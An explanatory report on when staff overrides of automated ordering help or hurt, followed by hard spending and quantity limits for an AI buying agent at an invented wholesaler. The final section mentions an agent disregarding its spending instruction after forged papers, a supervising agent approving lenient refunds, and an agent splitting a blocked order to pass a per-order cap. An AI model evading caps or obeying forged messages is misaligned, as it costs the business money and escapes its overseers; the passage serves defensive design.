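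Employees cut the proposed quantity in 8.6% of decisions. If the product had run out in the past week, the chance of a cut rose by 1.9 percentage points, a relative increase of 22%, after the researchers adjusted for differences such as store, weekday and product price. That estimate is imprecise, with a plausible range of 0.2 to 3.7 points. In the researchers' model, the probability of a stockout after an employee cuts an order is 0.37 if the product had recently run out and 0.15 if it had not.

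The employees' pay doesn't explain the cuts. They earned a fixed salary plus a bonus based on the store's annual profit, so they had no personal reason to keep stock low. The screen also labeled past sales as "sales", not as demand, so the wording didn't mislead them.

The researchers also calculated what would have happened if the software had refused certain cuts. They used records from two other stores, where employees had made 842 cuts, and 154 of these had led to stockouts. The last column below divides the estimated extra profit by the extra cost of holding stock.

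| Cuts the software refuses | Number refused | Share that had led to a stockout | Profit per extra $1 of holding cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller than average | 549 | 20% | $0.61 |
| Larger than average | 293 | 15% | $1.55 |
| After a stockout in the past week | 128 | 40% | $4.26 |

Refusing cuts after a stockout was by far the best of the three policies, although it affected the fewest orders. Even so, 60% of the cuts it would have refused did not lead to a stockout, and some of the employees who made them may have known that demand was about to fall. The calculation also assumes that employees would not change their behavior, for instance by cutting other orders.

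### Small tweaks and optimistic increases

Many companies let staff change the sales forecast before the software turns it into an order. In *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments*, Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2009) collected more than 60,000 forecasts, and the sales that followed, from a retailer and three manufacturers of food, medicines and cleaning products.

The three manufacturers in *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting* (Fildes and Goodwin, 2007) changed most of their forecasts, which reduced the average percentage error by 3.6 points. Large changes tended to help, while small ones did little good and often made forecasts worse. Fildes and Goodwin think people make large changes only when they have good information, because senior managers will notice if a large change goes wrong. Forecasters seemed to make some small changes mainly to show that they were doing their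 job. A consultant told the researchers that people in review meetings tend to change the forecasts they see first and let later ones through as they tire.

*Producing more efficient demand forecasts* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2006), an earlier analysis of the same companies, measured how often the manufacturers' forecasters at least moved the forecast in the right direction. Small increases were right 55% of the time, barely better than chance, and large increases 74%. Small reductions were right 63% of the time and large reductions 79%.

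Only the reductions improved accuracy on average. When forecasters lowered a forecast, the average error fell from 46.9% to 26.6%. When they raised one, it grew from 29.1% to 39.6%. The median error after an increase still fell, from 20.2% to 17.6%, so the typical increase helped slightly, but a minority that were far too optimistic raised the average error. If the manufacturers had made only the reductions, the average error across all the forecasts they changed would have fallen by about 9 percentage points instead of 3.6. Fildes and Goodwin attribute the excessive increases to general optimism and the enthusiasm of colleagues in sales and marketing.

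The supermarket results are evidence against a policy of allowing large changes and reductions and discouraging the rest, since refusing large cuts was profitable there and refusing small ones was not. The two studies measure different things. A forecast that is ten cases too high counts as just as wrong as one that is ten too low, but for an order, a shortage usually costs far more than a surplus. Large cuts can be well informed on average and still lose money because a few of them empty the shelf. The size of a change is therefore a weak substitute for knowing why the person made it.

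Fildes and Goodwin found that the retailer's forecasters often gave as their forecast the stock the company needed to avoid running out, rather than the sales they expected. Judged as sales predictions, their increases did badly, raising the average error from about 32% to 65%.

This confusion can be expensive when software adds its own safety stock. Suppose a planner at the wholesaler raises the yogurt forecast from 20 to 24 cases a day to be safe. The software calculates 5 × 24 + 18 = 138 cases instead of 118. The wholesaler carries 20 extra cases, at a cost of $10 a day, although the original 118 already included the protection the business wanted.

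*Forecast value added in demand planning* (Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets, 2025) combined about 147,000 forecasts from six studies. People's adjustments typically improved accuracy and reduced bias for only just over half of the products.

### Buyers who panic

Alibaba went further than the car-parts retailer and took the final decision away from its buyers for some products. *AI vs. Human Buyers* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) compared algorithms whose orders nobody could change with human buyers who could ignore the recommendations they received. Products ordered by the algorithms ran out less often, even though Alibaba kept less of them in stock. The comparison ran from August 2020 to November 2021 at Alibaba's Tmall business, according to Chicago Booth's *When Retail Buyers Panic, A.I. Keeps Calm*.

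During the COVID-19 lockdowns, the human buyers placed larger orders but ran out of stock more often. To explain how this can happen, Linwei Xin of the University of Chicago, one of the researchers, gives the example of a retailer that orders twice the normal amount during a lockdown. The delivery might take 30% longer, and the supplier might send 20% less than the retailer ordered.

With those figures, a yogurt buyer who doubles an order from 28 to 56 cases receives about 45, after 5.2 days instead of four. The wholesaler gets more yogurt in the end, but it expects to sell 24 cases during the extra 1.2 days, more than its safety stock of 18. If many buyers do this at once, they also start the bullwhip effect, and the supplier falls further behind.

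Alibaba's more advanced algorithms estimated how suppliers would respond to an order, so the algorithms could allow for the delay. A human buyer could also learn to do this, but one Tmall buyer might manage thousands of products, many of which rarely sold. The algorithms did best on these slow sellers. Handing them to the algorithms reduced the number of products per buyer by 70% and left buyers more time for popular goods.

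Three of the study's four authors worked for Alibaba, which had an interest in the result. Xin also thought people still had an advantage where a supplier shared inside information or where promotions and price changes required coordination with marketing. Alibaba has since extended automation from slow-selling products to all the products it sells directly on Tmall.

### Stronger reactions when the error comes from AI

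People may also override a system differently depending on whether they think it is AI. *Does AI Change How Demand Planners Adjust Forecasts?* (McKinley, Brau and colleagues, 2026) reports two laboratory experiments in which people adjusted forecasts from a system described as either AI or a traditional model. Participants reacted more strongly to errors when they believed an AI had made them, even when the two systems performed equally well. The researchers attribute this to people expecting more from AI and being more disappointed when it fails.

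The researchers also analyzed about 575,000 observations from a multinational retailer that was replacing a traditional forecasting model with an AI system. Here too, planners reacted more strongly to the AI's errors. They made smaller changes as the forecasts improved, which suggests that they noticed the improvement. Replacing a system changes many things besides its label, so the laboratory experiments are better evidence that the label itself matters.

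A strong reaction is sometimes right, so the planner needs to find out whether the cause of an error is still there before deciding how much to change. If the wholesaler's agent has lost its record of the 40 cases on order, it will make the same error tomorrow, and somebody should correct every yogurt order until the record is restored. If the forecast was too high because rain kept customers at home on Tuesday, cutting the order on Wednesday only adds a second error.

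Planners are likely to override an AI system more often just after a business introduces it, when they have little experience with it and its errors are recent. McKinley's coauthor Rebekah Brau warns that these overrides can make stock levels less stable, increasing inventory costs and leaving more shelves empty.

### What a person has to know, and what they stand to gain

An override is most likely to help when the person knows something relevant that the software doesn't. John Aloysius, another of McKinley's coauthors, cites a supplier's strike, a weather event and a competitor with supply problems. A reviewer can check whether such information justifies an override by working out how much it would have to change sales.

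For the yogurt, each one-case change in expected daily demand changes the order-up-to level by five cases. Cutting today's order from 28 cases to 8 therefore makes sense only if the person expects customers to want 16 cases a day instead of 20 for the next five days. The loss of a large customer might justify that, but a full refrigerator doesn't, because the software has already counted the stock in it.

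Even a well-informed person may have a reason to choose badly. FM magazine's *How human intervention can improve predictive analytics’ performance* describes managers who could overrule a model's advice on which products to stock in company-owned and independent stores. In company-owned stores, only 7% of their overrides rejected a product the model recommended. In independent stores the share was 37%, in line with what the store owners preferred, and the decisions were worse because many of the rejected products would probably have sold. The wholesaler could create the same problem by blaming its reviewers for spoiled yogurt but never for lost sales.

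Reviewers also need to learn from their mistakes, which is difficult with orders. A bad order that a reviewer approves leads to surplus in the warehouse, but if the reviewer refuses a good order for a new product, nobody finds out how well it would have sold. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet cite a theoretical model by de Véricourt and Gurkan in which a decision-maker sees results only after choosing to act. Even a perfectly rational decision-maker may then never learn how good the machine is and may keep overruling it indefinitely. The car-parts retailer avoided this problem by ignoring its buyers in some stores, which let it compare their decisions with the machine's.

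Written reasons would help too, because a company could compare them with later sales. In Fildes and Goodwin's survey of forecasters, 69% of companies said they recorded the reasons for adjustments, but none of the four companies the researchers observed did so effectively.

There is a further risk even when the software and the person each have a sensible plan. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet model a decision-maker who follows the software's policy with probability θ and otherwise returns to an older one:

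actual policy = θ × software's policy + (1 − θ) × old policy

They prove that the mixture can perform worse than either policy alone, even if the person rarely departs from the software's advice.

In the yogurt example, the software orders every day and keeps a total of 118 cases, enough for five days. A manager who used to order every other day kept about 140, enough for six. Under either plan, the risk of running out is about 5%. If the manager lets the software calculate the orders but skips one out of habit, the 118 cases have to last six days. Customers will want about 120 cases in that time, so the risk of running out rises to about 56%. Such an override can do harm even though the manager's old routine worked well.

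Most of the systems in these studies were not language models. They used sales and stock records to produce a number or a recommendation to keep or remove a product. The 5.77% loss at the car-parts retailer is therefore a poor guide to what overriding a language-model buying agent would cost. Such an agent can read a supplier's email about a strike, which may remove some of a person's advantage, although it would still miss what a supplier mentions only in private conversation. It can also make mistakes that the retailer's software could not, such as buying eggs for a kitchen without a stove, which people who work there can easily correct. A reviewer may be slower to overrule the agent, even with good reason, because it can write fluent justifications for its choices.

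Censorship bias should be less affected by the type of software. Sales records don't include customers who wanted yogurt but found the shelf empty, so a manager who relies on the sales total can underestimate demand whether a formula or a language model proposed the order.

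## What kind of intervention to allow

When people improve some orders and spoil others, a company can limit their intervention instead of letting them change any order. It can let them correct the sales forecast while the software sets the order. It can also limit the number of changes they make, block certain kinds of change, or ask them only for advice. Researchers have tested these arrangements, some in working businesses and others in a simulation or a classroom.

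### Correcting the forecast

*Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs* (Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele, 2025) describes an experiment at a chain of spare-parts shops, where software turns sales forecasts into stock decisions. The chain's buyers could change the forecast for some products before the software used it, while the software used its own forecast for the rest. The buyers' changes raised profit by 4.92% on average.

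In the earlier car-parts trial, by contrast, overrides reduced the profitability of flagged products by 5.77%. The two figures don't prove that correcting a forecast is better than overriding a decision. Buyers in the earlier trial could only keep or drop products that the software had already flagged as poor sellers, while those in the later one adjusted forecasts across 17,476 products. The percentages therefore refer to profit on different sets of products, and neither trial let some buyers correct forecasts and others override decisions.

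Having planners change the forecast instead of the order still has practical advantages. Suppose a hotel has been buying 4 cases of yogurt a day from the wholesaler, and it closes. If a planner lowers the daily forecast from 20 cases to 16, the software cuts today's order from 28 cases to 8. A planner who edits the order directly may subtract only the hotel's 4 cases and order 24, which is 16 too many. The next morning, the software still forecasts sales of 20 cases a day and orders enough to bring the total back up to 118.

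A wrong forecast correction also does more damage, because it distorts every later order until somebody removes it. Every correction therefore needs an end date, after which the software goes back to its own forecast.

Baek and colleagues made a more direct comparison of the two places to intervene, but used a language model (Google's Gemini 3 Flash) instead of a person. In InventoryBench, their set of 1,320 simulated ordering problems, the model either estimated demand and left the order to the formula, or was given the formula's order and set the final one. The score is profit as a share of what a buyer would earn by meeting all demand with nothing left over.

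| Where the model intervened | Artificial demand, reliable deliveries | Real fashion sales, reliable deliveries | Some orders never arrive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere (formula only) | 0.677 | 0.486 | 0.154 |
| At the forecast | 0.709 | 0.537 | 0.218 |
| At the final order | 0.689 | 0.525 | 0.385 |

With reliable deliveries, changing the forecast worked slightly better than changing the order, because the formula is more precise than the model at turning a forecast into an order. In the last column, each order had a one-in-four chance of never arriving. The formula kept counting lost goods as stock on order, but a model that decided the final order could ignore the formula and reorder. People who are allowed to correct forecasts therefore also need a way to correct stock records, or to change the order until the records are right.

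Intervening at the forecast also kept more of the formula's balance between surplus and shortage. Baek and colleagues raised the critical fractile from 0.50 to 0.95, which should make a buyer hold more stock. The share of periods with stock left over rose by 12.7 percentage points under the formula, 10.5 points when the model supplied the forecast, and 6.9 points when the model set the final order.

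### Many changes, few gains

In a web appendix to their study, Kesavan and colleagues report that 97% of the benefit from the spare-parts buyers' changes came from the fifth of products with the highest gross margin in the previous year. Gross margin here is units sold times margin per unit. In the second-lowest fifth, the buyers' changes reduced profit.

The buyers didn't concentrate on the products where they helped. Among established products, they changed the forecasts for 82% of those with high margins and 79% of those with low ones. The chain could have kept almost the whole benefit by having them review only the fifth of products with the highest margins, which it could have identified in advance from last year's figures. If the 24 buyers shared the range equally, each would review 146 products instead of 728. The best cutoff may differ at another company or in another year.

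The buyers helped most with new products, as in the car-parts trial. When they could make changes, the average squared forecast error for new products, adjusted for the number of stores, fell from 5.98 to 2.35, although only 521 of the products were new. For established products, it stayed at about 2.25.

The appendix also gives a condition for when changes reduce the spread of forecast errors. Let ε be the error in the software's forecast and η the buyer's change. The variance of the error after the change is

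var(ε + η) = var(ε) + var(η) + 2cov(ε, η)

Any change adds its own variance, var(η). The last term is negative if the buyer tends to lower forecasts that are too high and raise those that are too low. The changes help only if this term outweighs the added variance, which means

cov(ε, η) < −½ var(η)

At the spare-parts chain, the changes added about 2,361 to the variance and the last term subtracted about 4,130, so the variance fell by roughly 1,770. The buyers' average change was tiny, so they weren't just raising or lowering every forecast. They seem to have known something about individual products.

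A planner who picks the right direction more often than not can still make a forecast worse. Suppose the yogurt forecast is always wrong by 4 cases a day, too high as often as too low, and a planner always changes it by 4. If the planner picks the right direction, the error disappears, but if the planner picks the wrong one, it doubles to 8. The average squared error falls only if the planner is right more than 75% of the time. With changes of 2 cases, the planner needs to be right more than 62.5% of the time. A planner who is right two times out of three therefore increases the average squared error with changes of 4 but reduces it with changes of 2.

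Squared error and profit can improve by different amounts. The buyers' changes added more profit on products from large suppliers than on those from small ones, although accuracy improved by about the same small amount for both. A company that judges its planners only by forecast accuracy could take away their right to make changes where those changes increase profit.

Other evidence on forecast corrections is less favorable. Fildes and colleagues analyzed about 147,000 forecasts and found only weak evidence that forecasters made good use of information the algorithm lacked. The forecasters often seemed to respond to irrelevant cues. Removing the bias from the adjusted forecasts improved them, so a company may be able to improve its planners' corrections without forbidding them.

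Software can also learn how much weight to give a planner's judgment. *Demand Planning for the Digital Supply Chain* tests a method called *Human-Guided Learning*, in which an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the weights it gives to the planner's judgment and to its own prediction. If the planner predicts 16 cases a day, the software predicts 20, and past results justify equal weights, the forecast is 18. In a laboratory experiment and a field study, the method was more accurate than letting people adjust the forecast directly. It needs many past judgments about a product, so it is little help with a new one.

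### A limited number of overrides

Companies can also leave the forecast alone and limit how much workers can change the order. Zhao, Han and colleagues (2026), in *A Simple Solution to Improving Human Supervision of Algorithms*, tried this with 553 workers at a Chinese retailer that manages more than 59,000 smart vending machines and 4,000 products. They randomly assigned the workers to three groups. The first could not change the software's quantities, the second could change them freely, and the third could reduce the quantities of at most two products per machine.

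Compared with no overrides, unlimited overrides cut the stock in the machines by 1.95% but also cut sales by 1.19%. With the two-change limit, stock fell by 1.28% and sales did not fall. The limit preserved about two thirds of the stock reduction, so if it had removed overrides at random, sales should still have fallen by about 0.8%. Zhao and colleagues conclude that workers with only two changes chose better products to change, and their estimates of the overrides' effects support this.

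The yogurt wholesaler has about 18 cases left at the end of an average day, and holding them costs $9. Cutting that stock by 1.95% saves 18 cents a day, but losing 1.19% of sales costs $2.26. The limited version saves 12 cents and loses no sales. The saving is small because yogurt has a high margin and a low holding cost. It would be larger for a product that spoils overnight.

An earlier study suggests how many unrestricted overrides a limit might usefully prevent. FM magazine reports that managers at an auto-parts retailer overrode the software's stocking recommendations about 48% of the time in one product category. In 38% of all decisions, they overrode the software when they probably shouldn't have, which leaves roughly one good override in five. The managers were only slightly more likely to override where they had an advantage over the software. The odds of an override were 10% higher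 for a brand-new part than for a five-year-old one.

The limit at the vending company helped most with experienced workers and with products whose sales were growing. Zhao and colleagues also simulated a policy tailored to individual circumstances, which raised the probability of a sale by a further 9.1%. A business could start with one limit for everyone and loosen it for people whose overrides turn out well.

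Staff may resent a limit on how much they can intervene, but laboratory evidence suggests that they mind it less than a ban on intervening. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, 2020) reports that people were more willing to use an imperfect forecasting algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts, no matter how large an adjustment they were allowed. Letting staff make even small changes to orders may therefore be enough for them to accept the system.

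However, letting people intervene can make them more willing to use an algorithm without making the decisions more accurate. *Putting a Human in the Loop* (Sele and Chugunova, 2022) reports an online experiment in which 66% of participants preferred an algorithm's recommendations to equally accurate human ones when they had to delegate the decision completely. Letting them intervene raised the share by 7 percentage points but made the decisions less accurate. Greater acceptance is useful where staff could otherwise ignore the software. At the invented wholesaler, the agent places orders whether or not staff accept it, so an override is justified only if it improves the orders.

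A limit on overrides should never cover plain errors. If the wholesaler's buying agent loses its records and sends ten duplicate orders in a morning, a reviewer limited to two overrides would have to let eight through. The vending-machine workers were mostly using their judgment about demand, but a reviewer of a buying agent also finds orders that are clearly wrong, such as one sent to the wrong supplier, and needs to be able to stop all of them.

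### Refusing one kind of change

A company can also block only the changes it has reason to distrust. *Discretion in Automated Supermarket Replenishment* found that the best such rule in the supermarkets it studied was to block reductions to orders after a recent stockout. It also notes that the software could warn employees in these cases instead of blocking the change.

Employees were even more likely to cut an order when the software proposed more than they usually ordered, but those cuts didn't clearly make stockouts more likely. How often people make a type of change is therefore a poor guide to how much the company would gain by forbidding it.

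The result also depends on how much a company thinks an empty shelf costs it. Refusing small cuts earned $0.61 per extra dollar of holding cost, but this figure counts only the profit lost on the missing goods. The researchers cite an estimate that disappointing a customer costs a grocer a further six times that profit. With this cost included, even refusing small cuts returns more than $4 per dollar. The return would be lower if customers accepted a different brand of ham.

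### The final say or occasional advice

A buying agent can explain its orders in words. In a classroom experiment with 69 participants, Baek and colleagues tested what a person should do with that explanation. They registered their hypotheses in advance. Each participant could play three ordering games based on real sales data, each with a different arrangement.

| Who decided | Mean score |
|---|---|
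| The formula | 0.376 |
| A person who saw the formula's order | 0.466 |
| A language model that saw the formula's order | 0.482 |
| The same model, with a person's advice every four periods | 0.464 |
| A person who saw both recommendations and the model's reasons | 0.534 |

People with the final say scored about 11% higher than the model alone. People who could only advise the model scored 0.07 lower than those who decided, and slightly lower than the model without advice, though that last difference may be due to chance. Baek and colleagues warn that the result depends on the technology. A stronger model, or a better way to turn advice into quantities, could narrow or reverse the gap.

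The participants' changes suggest that they helped by correcting for problems the model missed. In one game, some shipments never arrived, but the records still showed them as on the way. The model didn't always detect this, so participants ordered more than it recommended. In the yogurt example, if the 40 cases on order are lost, the formula still includes them in its total of 90 and orders 28. A person who knows about the loss would order 68.

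In another game, where the product was a blazer, participants ordered less than the model recommended in summer and more as autumn approached. In all three games, they also tended to depart from the model's recommendation right after a jump in demand.

The model also does these things better than the formula. People helped because they and the model made different mistakes, not because they contributed a separate skill. A better model would make fewer mistakes for people to correct.

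An average gain could also hide a simpler pattern, in which weak players copy the model, strong players ignore it, and nobody does better than the better of the two would have done alone. Baek and colleagues found a way to check this, even though no participant played the same game both with and without the model. Let a be the better of a person's score without the model and the model's score alone, and let b be the person's score with the model's help. If Fₐ(t) and F_b(t) are the shares of people for whom a and b are at most t, then

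share of people who truly gain ≥ the largest value of Fₐ(t) − F_b(t)

For instance, if 70% of the separate scores are 0.5 or lower but only 20% of the joint scores are, at least half of the people must have gained. In the three games, this minimum share was 60%, 30% and 36%. The average gain measured this way was clearly positive in only one game. In the blazer game, where the model did well by itself, the average gain was slightly negative but not clearly different from zero.

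Experiments in other fields have been less encouraging. In a 2024 meta-analysis, which combined the results of many experiments, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone found that people working with AI often did no better than whichever of the two performed better alone. Baek and colleagues suggest that ordering is different because decisions follow one another, feedback comes late, and there are many clues about demand.

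The game may also have suited teamwork unusually well. The people working without the language model performed almost as well as the model did on its own (0.466 and 0.482), and the two made different errors. When software is far better than its reviewers, most of their changes would only add variance. The blazer game fits this explanation, but three games are too few to confirm it.

The classroom also differed from a working business. The participants were volunteers with nothing at stake, and each managed one product at a time. Each game began with no stock and only five past demand figures, which left more room for judgment than years of sales records would. Participants could see the full demand even after stock ran out, which protected them from the censorship bias found in the supermarkets. Gemini 3 Flash is also a small model that newer ones have surpassed.

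If the gain did carry over, a person's review would be worth its cost only on products that earn enough. The wholesaler's yogurt can earn at most 20 × $9.50 = $190 a day, so an improvement of 0.052 in the score is worth about $10, and a review costs $2. Even with the classroom's generous result, the improvement wouldn't cover the cost of a review for a product that earns less than about $38 a day.

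### Recommendations that a manager may ignore

A small shop may have too little sales data for sophisticated software, and its manager places the orders anyway. Li, Wang and Xu (2025), in *Replenishment Recommendation in Convenience Stores*, worked with a chain that introduced order recommendations in some shops but not others. The software used a moving average (the average of recent sales), and managers could depart from its recommendations.

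The shops with recommendations ordered earlier and in smaller amounts. Their service level, a measure of how reliably they could meet demand from stock, improved by 2.9% without extra inventory or lost sales. Managers also spent 36.5% less time on ordering, which may be the more valuable result for a shop run by one person.

Managers often ordered popular items earlier than the software recommended, or in larger amounts. In interviews, they said they expected demand to rise before the system could detect it. This is plausible, because a moving average changes only after demand does. They were more likely to postpone orders for slow-selling items because they worried about surplus stock.

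However, people's own explanations are weak evidence, and *The Value of Auto-Replenishment* attributes similar behavior to bias. Li and colleagues compared shops with and without the system, but managers in both could decide for themselves, so the comparison shows the value of the recommendations but doesn't isolate the value of the managers' changes. The chain could measure the effect of those changes by making the recommendations binding for some randomly chosen products.

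### Taking the right away

Amazon went furthest in the opposite direction. In the 2010s, an internal program called "hands off the wheel" moved much of the forecasting, ordering and pricing in its retail business from employees to software. The program shows that a very large retailer could work this way, but it wasn't a controlled experiment, so it doesn't show how much the employees' overrides had been worth.

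The experiments give mixed support for a ban. At the vending company, banning overrides protected sales better than complete freedom, but the limit of two changes did as well on sales and needed less stock. If the spare-parts chain had banned forecast corrections, it would have given up the 4.92%. A ban makes most sense for low-earning products with long sales histories, where people's changes brought little benefit or did harm.

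A company can stop people from changing order quantities but still let them choose which products to stock. George Mason University's account of the car-parts trial suggests that buyers might pick the products and the software might then divide them among the stores. This would use what buyers hear from suppliers and spare them thousands of small decisions, although the trial didn't test this arrangement.

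### Matching the right to the order

The choices below combine results from different companies with the worked examples, so a business should try them on some of its products first. Two people may need different rights over the same product if only one of them knows something the software doesn't.

| Product or order | What the person knows | Right to allow | Precaution |
|---|---|---|---|
| New product | What suppliers or customers say about demand | Correct the forecast | Give each correction an end date |
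| Established product that earns a lot | News that will change sales, such as a lost customer | Correct the forecast | Ask for expected sales, not a safe stock level |
| Established product that earns little | Only that the order looks too large | No change to the quantity | Audit a sample |
| Many routine products at one site | Which few sell badly there | A small number of reductions | Warn about or refuse cuts after a stockout |
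| Seasonal product with little sales history | How season or fashion affects demand | Final say after reading the system's reasons | Use only where the margin covers the person's time |
| Product with a lost delivery or false stock count | What is really on the shelf or on the way | Correct the record, and change orders until it is right | Count the stock or ask the supplier |
| Delivery that would cause overtime | How busy the warehouse will be | Move the order to another day | Compare the overtime with the extra storage cost |
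| Duplicate order or wrong supplier | That the order is plainly wrong | Stop it, with no limit on the number | Find the cause before the next order |

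## Limits the buying agent cannot exceed

One reviewer at the wholesaler reads only 160 of the agent's 1,000 daily orders and can't stop the rest. Hard limits apply to all 1,000, because software outside the AI model checks each order before it goes out. These checks cost almost nothing to run, but they only catch errors that show up in details the software can compare, such as a price, a quantity or a supplier's name.

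### Why an instruction is not a limit

A company can write "never spend more than $5,000 on one order" in a buying agent's instructions. That sentence is then part of the model's input, along with supplier emails, colleagues' requests and the model's own notes. The model will usually comply, but a persuasive message can lead it to disregard the instruction, as the forged company papers did in Project Vend.

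With a hard limit, the agent can't send a purchase order itself. It fills in a request with the supplier, product, quantity and price, and the purchasing system compares these with a table of limits. If the table allows $5,000 and the order is for $5,001, the system refuses it. The agent's reasons for the order don't affect the result, because the program that checks the limits never reads them. This works only if the agent can't edit the table and doesn't have the company's card numbers or its passwords for supplier websites.

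A second AI agent is no substitute for a limit the buying agent cannot exceed. In Project Vend's second phase, the supervising agent announced that all financial decisions needed its approval. Anthropic reports that discounts then fell by about 80% and that the shop gave away half as many items. But the supervisor also tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits, and it approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. Both agents ran on the same underlying model and shared many of its weaknesses. The increase in refunds also shows that a limit has to cover every way money can leave the business.

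If the agent emails a supplier, "We'll take 500 cases at that price," the supplier may reasonably treat this as an order, although nothing has passed through the purchasing system. To prevent this, the wholesaler can agree with its suppliers in advance that only a purchase order with a number from that system counts as an order.

### What to limit

The settings below are invented for the wholesaler, whose average order is worth $800. An order that breaks a limit waits for a person.

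| Limit | Setting | What it stops | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value per order | $5,000 | One order for $49,000 | Ten orders for $4,900 |
| Value per supplier in any 24 hours | $10,000 | The third of those ten orders | Ten orders to ten suppliers |
| Value per type of goods in any 24 hours | Twice the usual amount | Orders spread over many suppliers | Overspending that stays below double |
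| Quantity | A formula, given below | 280 cases instead of 28 | The right quantity of the wrong product |
| Price per unit | 10% above the agreed price | Yogurt at $45 a case instead of $30 | A 2% markup on every order |
| Suppliers and goods | An approved list | A product the business has never bought | A bad order for an approved product |
| Contract length | 90 days | A three-year contract | A short contract that renews automatically |
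| Supplier bank details | The agent can't change them | Payment to an account named in a forged email | A fraud that also deceives the person who checks |

An agent can easily get around a cap on each order by splitting a purchase. Suppose a wholesaler's agent tries to order $49,000 of packaging, and the system blocks the order because the cap is $5,000. If the agent splits the purchase into ten orders of $4,900, all ten pass. With a cumulative cap of $10,000 per supplier, the first two orders pass, for a total of $9,800, but the system blocks the third because it would bring the total to $14,700. The wholesaler has then committed $9,800 instead of $49,000.

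This can happen even if the agent isn't trying to evade the cap. An agent that loses its records may place the same $4,900 order ten times, as the café's agent did on a smaller scale with disposables. The cumulative cap limits total spending in either case.

A daily spending cap should cover the previous 24 hours instead of the calendar day. If the total resets at midnight, the agent can spend $9,800 just before and another $9,800 just after. The system also has to add each order to the total at the moment of approval. Otherwise, ten orders that arrive within the same second could each pass a check against a total of zero.

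Someone also has to decide which purchases each cap covers. The wholesaler spends $800,000 on a normal day, so an extra $49,000 of packaging wouldn't exceed a company-wide daily cap of $1 million. If it normally spends $6,000 a day on packaging, the extra $49,000 would exceed a daily cap of $12,000 on that category.

A quantity limit can fail if it doesn't account for units. If the agent orders 28 pallets of yogurt instead of 28 cases, a program that checks only the number 28 will accept the order. At 60 cases to a pallet and $30 a case, the order is worth $50,400, and the cap on value stops it.

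A cap on cash misses long contracts because the first payment is small. An electricity contract at $900 a month passes a $5,000 cap, but over three years it commits the business to $32,400. (The café's agent signed a contract of that length.) The system should instead compare the cap with

committed amount = monthly charge × months until the buyer can leave + exit fee

If the wholesaler could leave the same contract after three months for a fee of $500, it would commit only $3,200, and the contract could pass. This calculation works only if the monthly charge is known. If the charge depends on use, a separate limit on the contract's length is safer.

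Spending limits don't help when a thief posing as the wholesaler's yogurt supplier emails it about a new bank account. The next monthly invoice, for 600 cases at $30, is genuine, but the wholesaler pays the $18,000 into the thief's account. The agent should have no permission to change bank details. An employee should confirm each change by phoning a number already on file, because the number in the email may belong to the thief. US law on who bears such losses may change. The Uniform Law Commission's *New ULC Study and Drafting Committees* (2026) announces a fast-track review, with the American Law Institute, of the rules on fraudulent checks and wire transfers.

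### A cap on quantity

No single number suits every product, so the purchasing system has to calculate the largest order it will accept. One way is

largest order = k × u × (L + 1) − (H + O)

Here u is average daily usage, L is the lead time in days, H is the stock on hand, O is the stock on order, and k is an allowance for uncertainty. The first part is the most stock the business is willing to have on hand and on order combined, and the second part is its current total.

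With k at 1.5, the limit on the wholesaler's total yogurt is 1.5 × 20 × 5 = 150 cases. The wholesaler has 50 cases in stock and 40 on order, so the largest order it can place is 60. The system therefore accepts the correct order of 28 and refuses the mistaken order of 280. If the agent forgets the 40 cases on order and asks for 68, the system refuses that too, provided it takes H and O from its own records and not from the agent.

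The formula also limits the effect of repeated errors. Without a cap, the agent that did not account for its open orders bought 312 cases in four days. If the system cuts each request to the largest quantity allowed, the agent gets 60 cases on the first day and 20 on each of the next three, or 120 in all. The total stays at or below 150 cases no matter how long the agent repeats the error.

But the cap depends on an accurate stock count. If the count misses all 50 cases in the warehouse, the formula allows 150 − 40 = 110, and the agent's mistaken order for 78 passes. A second ceiling that ignores stock, such as three days' average sales (60 cases), would stop this order. It would also stop an order for 78 if the warehouse really were empty and that order were correct, so a person has to physically check the stock in both cases.

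The choice of k affects both holding costs and the risk of running out. The order-up-to level for the yogurt is 118 cases, so a cap of 150 leaves room for at most 32 extra cases, which would cost $16 a day to hold. If a cautious manager sets k at 1.1, the total can't exceed 110 cases, and the risk of running out rises from 5% to about 19%.

The same k can also be too tight for one product and loose for another. For example, a sauce that sells one case a day on average, with a standard deviation of one case, has an order-up-to level of 5 + 1.645 × √5, or almost 9 cases. With k at 1.5, the cap is 7.5 cases, so the system would keep blocking correct orders. For slow sellers, a better cap is the order-up-to level plus a few days' sales.

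Promotions need a higher u, which a person should enter with an end date. If the agent could raise u itself, a forged email about a promotion would be enough to raise the cap.

### When a cap helps and when it only costs money

Chen, Hu and Li (2022), in *Algorithmic Decision-Making Safeguarded by Human Knowledge*, worked out mathematically when a bound set by a person improves an algorithm's decisions. In their basic model, the algorithm proposes a number A, a person sets a cap C, and the business uses whichever is smaller. Let l(x) be the loss from choosing x instead of the best decision, x*. The average benefit of the cap is

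E[(l(A) − l(C)) × 1(A > C)]

The last factor is 1 when the proposal exceeds the cap and 0 otherwise, so only proposals above the cap count. For each of these, the cap avoids the loss the algorithm's proposal would have caused but adds the loss from using the cap instead.

A cap at or above the best decision, x*, can't do harm, because it only cuts proposals that are even further from x*. A cap below x* also cuts good proposals. For the yogurt, the best total is 118 cases, so a cap of 150 never cuts a correct order, but a cap of 110 often does. The ideal cap would equal x*, but the business needs the algorithm because it doesn't know x*.

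A cap helps little when the software has good data. Suppose the software estimates average yogurt sales from 100 days of accurate records, and daily sales have a standard deviation of 5 cases. Its typical error is 5/√100, or half a case. According to Chen and colleagues' result for this situation, a fixed cap half a case or more below the true average is certain to make the estimate worse. Few managers know average demand to within half a case. If they set the cap high to be safe, it hardly ever applies.

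Chen and colleagues found three situations in which a cap can help even when data are plentiful. In one, the algorithm lacks information about the market. Pricing software at a gas station may recommend $5.10 a gallon without accounting for the station around the corner that charges $4.80, and a manager who knows this can cap the price at $5.00. In another, the algorithm uses the wrong model, such as one in which sales fall in a straight line as the price rises when they actually fall along a curve. A person can then keep the algorithm's price close to the tested price that earned the most.

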